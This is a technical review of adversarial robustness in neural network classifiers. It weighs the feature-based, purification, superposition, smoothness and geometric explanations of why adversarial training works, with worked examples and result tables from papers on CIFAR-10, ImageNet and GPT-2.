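Robustness comes partly from learning different features. Adversarially trained networks rely less on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training also produces a somewhat robust network if the training images contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. But that network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, and some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial training drops fragile features, removes small unwanted components from good ones, or reduces the overlap between features that share neurons.

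### Why the most accurate classifier can be fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

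Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign of the average correct 0.1% of the time. The same attack barely changes the reliable feature, which keeps its 95% accuracy.

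Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The limit arises because the reliable feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these right, so it must usually follow the weak features when they contradict the reliable one. An attacker can create the same contradiction on the other 95% of inputs by shifting the weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it misclassifies at least four-fifths of the inputs the attacker shifts.

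More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict comes from the data distribution. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough extra examples make a classifier robust, though the number required can be very large. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their own model, adversarial training is necessary to make a common type of linear classifier robust. Ordinary training gives this classifier over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

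Real data may not contain such a conflict. If the reliable feature were always correct, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy through adversarial training, but Wu and colleagues' large vision transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy with far more data. Because the loss shrinks with more data and larger networks, an unavoidable conflict cannot explain all of it, though it could still explain the gap that remains.

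### Passing features on through training images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general claim about image datasets. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

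$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. In the example above, the attack changes a weak feature's average agreement from 0.03 to −0.03, but lowers the reliable feature's only from 0.90 to 0.84. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

The group rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set to test whether robust features alone can make a network robust. For each image, they started from an unrelated training image and changed it over 1,000 steps until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, features that the robust network did not use should no longer have helped predict it. As a control,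 they built a second set in the same way using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on normal images with ℓ2 attacks.

| Training method | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
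| Ordinary | Rebuilt from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The images rebuilt from the robust network produced a partly robust classifier without any attack during training, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment and measured 18.93% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, so the effect is real but small. They conclude that robust features in the training data are not enough and that the model's own weaknesses also matter.

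In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. They used an ordinarily trained network to perturb each training image slightly until the network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A person would see, for example, a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

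| Training labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would give 10%.

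Although its accuracies are lower, the fixed order gives the stronger evidence, because with random labels the perturbation can slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label rises from 0 to 0.1, which a network could learn from. Gabriel Goh showed in a published comment that this happens to some extent.

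When the wrong labels follow a fixed order, every dog image has the same wrong label, so robust features consistently predict the wrong class. If the network relied on them, it would misclassify nearly every normal test image. Its 43.7% accuracy on those images therefore shows that the perturbations contain patterns that help classify real photographs.

This would also explain why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for, because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

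### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that avoids these shared patterns. The attack pushes one network f towards a wrong class t while pushing ten other networks towards the correct class y. It minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with the fixed class order. The table gives results for ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255.

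| Measurement | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Same example succeeds on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels on test images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools the original network almost every time, but a new network learns nothing useful about normal images from the attack's perturbations. The new network learns the relabelling that a person would see, so it labels a normal image of a dog as the next class in the order.

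The 2.5% probably exaggerates the contrast. The attack pushes ten networks towards the correct class, so it may add evidence for that class to the image, which would make the shifted labels easier to learn. This doesn't affect the main result, since the original network still fails on images that other networks classify easily.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. A network stopped after one epoch was still robust. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels, as in the label-noise account of robust overfitting.

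In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original group replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing a network's other flaws would still leave it vulnerable. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to fool new networks also taught those networks nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots of one set of weights.

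The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Features can explain why PGD examples transfer, but removing non-robust features from the data would not by itself make a network robust. Adversarial training doesn't need to separate the two causes, because its attack raises the current network's loss in any way it can.

### Are non-robust features useful to other learning methods?

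All the networks in these experiments learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help methods that learn without labels. They trained networks on the rebuilt image sets using contrastive learning (which matches different views of the same image), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden patches) and diffusion models. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned.

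Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods, including ordinary supervised training, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same design. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method rather than real features of the images.

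However, the low ratio has a simpler explanation. Each image in the non-robust set looks like the unrelated photograph it started from, with a faint pattern that matches its new label. Training without labels does little to make a model learn that pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label well. The low ratio therefore doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which tested only whether the patterns help classify new photographs.

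The poor transfer of attacks is more informative. If fragile patterns depended only on the data, networks should share them however they were trained. Engstrom and colleagues had already noted that some useful features might be learnable only by certain network designs.

### Reducing, dropping or purifying features

Adversarial training doesn't have to remove a fragile feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes that form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. The best ordinary classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance, so a direction with a small mean can count heavily if its variance is even smaller. Under an ℓ2 attack, training learns the same means but replaces a variance v with

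$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ tends to grow with the perturbation budget. Suppose that one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. With 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile direction loses most of its influence, but the classifier still uses it.

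Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose in *Feature Purification* that ordinary training learns mostly good features, but that small, dense mixtures of other patterns also build up in the weights of each hidden neuron. In their account, adversarial training removes most of these mixtures and keeps the features.

A single neuron shows why such a mixture is dangerous. Suppose that images consist of patterns at right angles to one another, and that a neuron gives a weight of 1 to the pattern it should detect and 0.03 to each of 1,000 others. If ten of the others appear in an image with random signs, they change the neuron's output by only about 0.1. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that pushes against all the weights at once. The weight vector has length 1.38, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.8 lowers the output by 1.10, from 1 to −0.10. If training shrinks the unwanted weights to 0.003, the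 neuron still detects the same pattern, but the vector's length falls to about 1.00 and the same attack leaves an output of 0.20.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory assumes that each image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise, and that the label depends on those patterns. For a two-layer network, they prove that ordinary training leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size, whereas adversarial training with a simple gradient attack makes it robust to every perturbation of that size. They also prove that no linear classifier can achieve this. The robustness result is notable because training against a weak attack doesn't guarantee robustness to all attacks in deep networks, as the earlier sections on catastrophic overfitting show. Experiments on CIFAR-10 illustrate the idea in deeper networks, but the proof covers only the simplified two-layer setting.

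A network that drops a useful feature loses information about the label, so its clean accuracy should fall. Clean accuracy need not fall if the network purifies its features instead, because it keeps that information.

The relabelling experiment limits how far purification can explain adversarial examples. Goh pointed out that a feature can count as non-robust if it combines a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that an attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part. With labels shifted in a fixed order, a new network would then learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on normal images. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, so contamination by useless parts can't be the whole explanation. Contamination by a mixture of small amounts of other useful patterns could still be part of it, because a perturbation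 along that mixture would carry information about the label.

### Features that share neurons

In the superposition account, networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they have too few dimensions for their features, rather than because of the way training builds up weights, as in the purification account. A network layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. The overlap causes little interference while few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and make their interference add up. If one feature's direction has an inner product of 0.2 with those of twenty others, adding 0.1 to each of the twenty raises the network's reading of the first by 0.4, even though the attacker has not changed that feature.

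Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this interference causes adversarial examples, and they found that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to explain the reduction using the distinction between robust and non-robust features. The study uses a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them:

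$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The loss is the squared difference between x and x̂. Each input value is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and set to zero unless it exceeds a threshold S, called the sparsity. At S = 0.9, each feature is active in 10% of inputs. Adversarial training gives equal weight to clean inputs and inputs altered by a one-step ℓ2 attack. A feature counts as dropped if its column of weights in W has a length below 0.01.

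When all 100 features had the same size, adversarial training dropped more of them than ordinary training did at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi then multiplied 30 features, labeled robust, by 6.0 and the other 70, labeled non-robust, by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

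### Was the toy result built in?

The chosen feature sizes largely explain this result. The attack's length was 10% of the average input length, which the 30 large features almost entirely determine. Calculated from the data settings, the attack's length is about 1.4 at S = 0.78 and 0.9 at S = 0.90. A small feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack is about five to seven times as long as that maximum. It could raise 22 to 45 small features from zero to full strength at once. An active large feature is always above 4.6, so the same attack is far too small to erase it.

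The small features also matter little to the loss. Missing one completely adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, while missing a large one can add 36, which is 900 times as much. Representing the small features therefore reduces the error very little, but an attack that manipulates them can increase it a lot, so it would be surprising if adversarial training kept them. Elimadi acknowledges that models can be sensitive to the ratio of feature sizes, but reports only one ratio for the labelled features.

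Size is also a poor substitute for the original definition of a non-robust feature. For Ilyas and colleagues, such a feature helps predict a label, and an attack can reverse that relationship. The toy model has no labels, only independent numbers to copy. A control with random noise of the same length as the attack would show whether the features disappear because of the attack or because any disturbance that large hides them. Testing many size ratios would show whether the cut-off follows the attack's length.

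The experiment with equal-sized features avoids this problem, but it can't show that adversarial training drops non-robust features in particular, because all its features are equally robust. Elimadi reports instead that the dropped features interfered more with the others. This measurement is doubtful because it rescales the weights before comparing their directions. A dropped feature's weights are almost zero, so their direction may mean very little.

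The choice of sparsity levels limits the result further. Elimadi tested S = 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 because adversarial training consistently dropped more features in that range. At 0.7 and below, both training methods dropped most features. At 0.98 and above, both kept all 100 features in 20 dimensions, or five per dimension. Even where adversarial training dropped 70, the remaining 30 still shared those 20 dimensions. The toy study therefore supports only the narrower claim that adversarial training can reduce superposition by dropping features when they are small relative to the attack and space is limited.

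### Evidence from larger networks

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can expand the set of features in larger networks. If robustness can improve while the number of features grows, a network doesn't need to drop features to become robust, and more superposition doesn't always mean more vulnerability.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. One copy received further ordinary training on a billion tokens, and others received adversarial training on the same text with a ten-step attack on the embeddings. The attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy and by 1.64 in the ordinary copy. Both copies completed sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with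 the correct name more than 99% of the time.

The study counted features using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. On the name task, the robust model had 1,196 active dictionary entries, 26% fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612. The autoencoder also reconstructed the robust model's activity with 2.65% less error.

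These results fit the superposition account, but they don't show that the robust model dropped features. Both dictionaries were fixed at 12,288 entries, and virtually all of them were in use. The robust model used fewer entries on this task, which could happen if it had dropped features or if purified features responded to fewer unrelated words.

Having fewer active features also didn't always make the model's computation simpler. The study looked for the smallest circuit, or set of internal connections, that reproduced a given share of the model's behaviour on the name task.

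| Share of behaviour reproduced | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needs far fewer connections for a nearly complete reproduction, but more for a rough one. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other adversarially trained copies and with a second collection of text. The study tested circuits only at widely spaced sizes, so it may have missed smaller differences where the results tied. Its main comparison used only one task because the robust model had become worse at the other.

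Network size may help explain why the number of features can either rise or fall. Lee and Chung found that larger networks had fewer unlearnable training images. MobileNet-V2, which is smaller than a ResNet-18, had the most, at 8,979. When they reconstructed images from a ResNet-18's internal features, the images it could learn were still recognisable, while the others became noise or distorted shapes.

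Lee and Chung infer that some images depend on robust features that a small network can't represent. A large network could then gain robust features while losing fragile ones, so its total number of features could rise or fall. Losing features is not always beneficial, since networks also lose features shared between classes during robust overfitting. Counting features is therefore a weak test of these accounts unless robust and fragile features are counted separately.

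## Does robustness come from a smoother function or a different geometry?

Smoothness explains much of adversarial robustness. Adversarial training makes a network's loss flatter and closer to linear around each image, and training for these properties directly gives most of the robustness of PGD adversarial training, sometimes with less computation. A newer explanation is based on the geometry of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both explanations are compatible with the feature account, because flattening the loss also changes the patterns the network relies on.

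### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

For a small perturbation δ, the gradient predicts how much the loss changes:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

The attacker controls only the last term. Its largest value within the budget is ε times a norm of the gradient, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

The star marks the dual norm, the largest value that δᵀ∇L can take when δ has size 1. This norm depends on the threat model. The last column of the table gives the predicted rise in the loss for a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1.

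| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of the gradient | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2, the length | 0.23 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞, the largest absolute value | 0.20 |

To first order, PGD adversarial training therefore minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) derives this link and shows that training on equal parts clean and attacked images halves the penalty's weight. With an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is the one Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

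They also prove that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient in a newly initialised network grows with the square root of the number of inputs d, almost regardless of the architecture. In a single neuron, typical initial weights have size 1/√d, which keeps the output on the same scale for any number of inputs. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the output in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, which is about d × 1/√d = √d. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the sum is seven times as large. This growth persisted after ordinary and PGD training, although stronger regularisation weakened it.

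The first-order approximation fails when the gradient changes within the allowed set. If moving s brightness levels raises the loss by 0.1s + 0.05s², the gradient at the image gives an estimated rise of 0.8 at s = 8, but the true rise is 4.0. The approximation can also overestimate the rise. In the single-step training runs that *SORA* describes, the loss curves so much that a full step can lower it.

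A small gradient can also indicate masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images. For three network designs, it was on average 50 to 100 times as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training, as the account predicts. But the ordinary ResNet-50 withstood PGD-10 on 0.25% of the images, and its gradient on those averaged 0.03. The robust ResNet-50's gradient averaged 11.78 on the images where it withstood the attack. AutoAttack then broke the ordinary network on every image.

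### From the gradient to the operator norm

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, replace the gradient of the loss with the Jacobian J, the matrix that turns a small change v in the image into a change Jv in the network's output scores. Its operator norm is the largest change in the scores that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

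$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|J(x)\,v\|_q$$

Here p is the attacker's norm and q is the norm that measures the change in the scores. The operator norm of J is data-dependent because J differs from image to image. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. When the network is confident and right, this difference is almost zero, so the gradient is also almost zero, even if the operator norm of J is large.

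Roth and colleagues prove that PGD training is equivalent to penalising this norm under three conditions. The attack must maximise the change in the scores instead of the cross-entropy, its step size before projection must tend to infinity, and the whole allowed set must lie within one linear piece of the network. Each attack step then multiplies the perturbation by J and Jᵀ and rescales it. This is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most.

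Suppose J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. A perturbation that starts at (0.6, 0.8) changes the scores by 1.97. One step moves it to (0.99, 0.15), where it changes them by 2.97, close to the maximum of 3. If the two stretches were closer in size, the method would need more steps. Roth and colleagues conclude that gradient penalties and single-step training protect poorly against iterative attacks because one step is often too few.

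On CIFAR-10, a network trained with an operator-norm penalty, tuned to match the clean accuracy of PGD training, was as robust as the PGD-trained network under a ten-step attack. A penalty on the norms of the weight matrices, which limits the network's slope everywhere, barely helped. PGD training and the operator-norm penalty both made the network more stable around real images but left its stability unchanged at random points far from the data, so smoothness seems to matter only near the data. Replacing PGD training with the operator-norm penalty saves no computation, because finding the operator norm takes as many passes through the network as the PGD attack.

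### The length of the decision boundary

For a classifier with two classes, adversarial training also shortens the decision boundary. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, build on an earlier result that rewrites adversarial training as the clean error plus a penalty. If the classifier u gives each input the answer 0 or 1, the penalty is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u) = \int \Big(\max_{B_\varepsilon(x)} u - u(x)\Big)\,d\varrho_0(x) + \int \Big(u(x) - \min_{B_\varepsilon(x)} u\Big)\,d\varrho_1(x)$$

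where B_ε(x) contains every input within ε of x, and ϱ₀ and ϱ₁ describe how the inputs of each class are distributed. The two integrals, one for each class, add up to the boundary error from the derivation of TRADES.

As ε shrinks, TV_ε approaches the length of the boundary, weighted by how densely the data lie along it. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a unit square and the two classes are equally common near the boundary. With ε = 0.01, the strip within ε of a straight boundary of length 1 has area 0.02. The classifier is right on half the inputs in that strip, so an attacker can cause errors on another 1% of the data. For a winding boundary three times as long, the figure would be about 3%, provided its bends are much wider than ε.

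A boundary through empty space adds nothing to the TV_ε penalty, however steeply the scores change there. A robust classifier can therefore be almost constant within each class and change abruptly between classes, which fits Roth and colleagues' finding that limiting the slope everywhere hardly helps. The exact result assumes that the classifier can take any shape, which no real network can. Bungert and Schmitt don't train any networks, but they derive formulas for the generalised gradients of TV_ε that could lead to training algorithms with stronger guarantees.

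### Can a gradient penalty replace the attack?

If smoothness is what makes a network robust, imposing it directly should produce robustness without adversarial examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on unaltered ImageNet images, starting from an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. They compared the result with PGD-3 training from the same kind of starting point. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three budgets.

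| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At the usual budget of 4/255, the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. The gap shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.4 as the budget falls, as it should if the penalty misses only the higher-order effects. (A network trained with PGD at a smaller budget might restore some of the gap.)

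Earlier gradient penalties did much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this to the activation function. Clean accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy barely rose when they applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function, the penalty gave almost the same clean and robust accuracy as PGD training. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so a small gradient on one piece is little evidence that the gradient is small on the next. Roth and colleagues' claim that gradient penalties are inadequate may therefore hold mainly for ReLU networks, which their theory assumes.

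### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, address the second-order effects. They found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its loss with respect to the image. Using a quadratic approximation of the loss, they then proved that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that fools a two-class network satisfies

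$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

where g is the gradient, ν is the largest curvature and c is how far the loss must rise before the answer changes. If c and the length of g are both 1, the bound is nearly 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12. At the same slope, more curvature leaves a smaller guaranteed distance.

Their method, CURE, adds to the clean loss a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short distance h:

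$$\left\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\right\|^2$$

The direction z is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1, because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. CURE fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network for 20 epochs. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Clean, CURE | Clean, PGD training | Under PGD-20, CURE | Under PGD-20, PGD training |
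|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 83.1% | 87.3% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reaches 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of PGD training, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the PGD figures from Mądry and colleagues, who trained without early stopping. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result. An attack with 100 steps lowered the larger network's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

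### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest error of the straight-line prediction anywhere in the allowed set:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

In the example where the loss rises by 4.0 instead of the predicted 0.8, γ is at least 3.2. An attack can raise the loss by at most the predicted rise plus γ, so the method, local linearity regularisation or LLR, minimises

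$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\left|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

where δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the prediction is worst. Finding it takes a search like PGD, but a short one is enough. When Qin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-step search and μ = 0, LLR kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack. PGD training with two steps kept 0%. (Gowal and colleagues' two-step PGD training with early stopping avoided this failure.)

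Qin and colleagues also retrained the competing methods with a smooth activation function. The table gives their results for a WideResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack and a stronger attack that targets every wrong class.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
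| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

The stronger attack lowers accuracy by 8.0 points for PGD training but by only 3.1 points each for CURE and LLR. A straighter loss surface is easier to attack well, so a weak test overstates robustness less. Under the strongest attack, CURE's accuracy is 3.4 points lower than PGD training's, and LLR's is 2.3 points higher. The published CURE model's accuracy under attack was only 37.57%, so much of CURE's improvement here comes from better training settings.

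On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy after 7 hours on 128 TPU cores. PGD training reached 39.7% after 36 hours. But Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, and the PGD baseline used a 30-step attack, far more steps than most later work needs. By the earlier estimate of 2 units per attack step and 3 per weight update, a ten-step attack would have cut the 36 hours to about 13. At ε = 16/255, both methods fell to about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower than PGD's.

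These experiments show that smoothness near the data is enough for much of the robustness, but they are weaker evidence that adversarial training works by producing smoothness. LLR minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack, so any account of robustness would predict its success. Robustness also means that a network's output class doesn't change within ε, so saying that robust networks are stable near the data partly repeats the definition. The smoothness account would be more informative if it predicted when training fails to produce smoothness on new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking gap between gradient norms on training and test images, but the first-order formula does not explain it.

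### The dimension account

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study all the inputs to which a network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9, not just those near photographs. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold, and most of the inputs in it do not look like photographs. They hypothesise that the set extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it, so a photograph of a dog is always near something the network confidently classifies as a cat.

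To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ_j are the variances along the samples' principal directions. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6.

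CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class have a ratio of about 10, out of 3,072 possible dimensions. Samples from an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 have a ratio of about 3,060. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust network. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

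Salvatore and colleagues support the hypothesis with a model that treats the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The distances they measured in real networks also shrank as the ratio grew. Samples from most networks look like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and the ratios for those classes were only 80 to 140.

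### What the dimension measures

The evidence for this account is correlational, because none of the 18 networks was trained to lower the ratio. Smoothness could produce both trends, since a smoother network requires a larger change to turn noise into a confident prediction.

The threshold of 0.9 also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. On test images they classify correctly, ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones give it only 60% to 70%. The set for a robust network therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs of the class. If nine wrong classes have equal scores, the correct class needs a lead of 4.4 to reach a probability of 0.9. Halving all the scores doesn't change the network's predictions or its true robust accuracy, but an image then needs a lead of 8.8 in the original scores to enter the set. A fairer comparison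 would set each network's threshold at its typical confidence on correctly classified test images.

The word "dimension" is also misleading. A network's probabilities change continuously, so a small enough change in any direction keeps a sample above 0.9. The set therefore has 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, and the ratio measures only how unevenly the samples spread. A million samples of pure uniform noise would give a ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's figure of 3,060 suggests that its samples had barely moved from their starting noise. That fits the claim that the set is close to everything, but it also means that the ratio and the distance largely measure the same thing.

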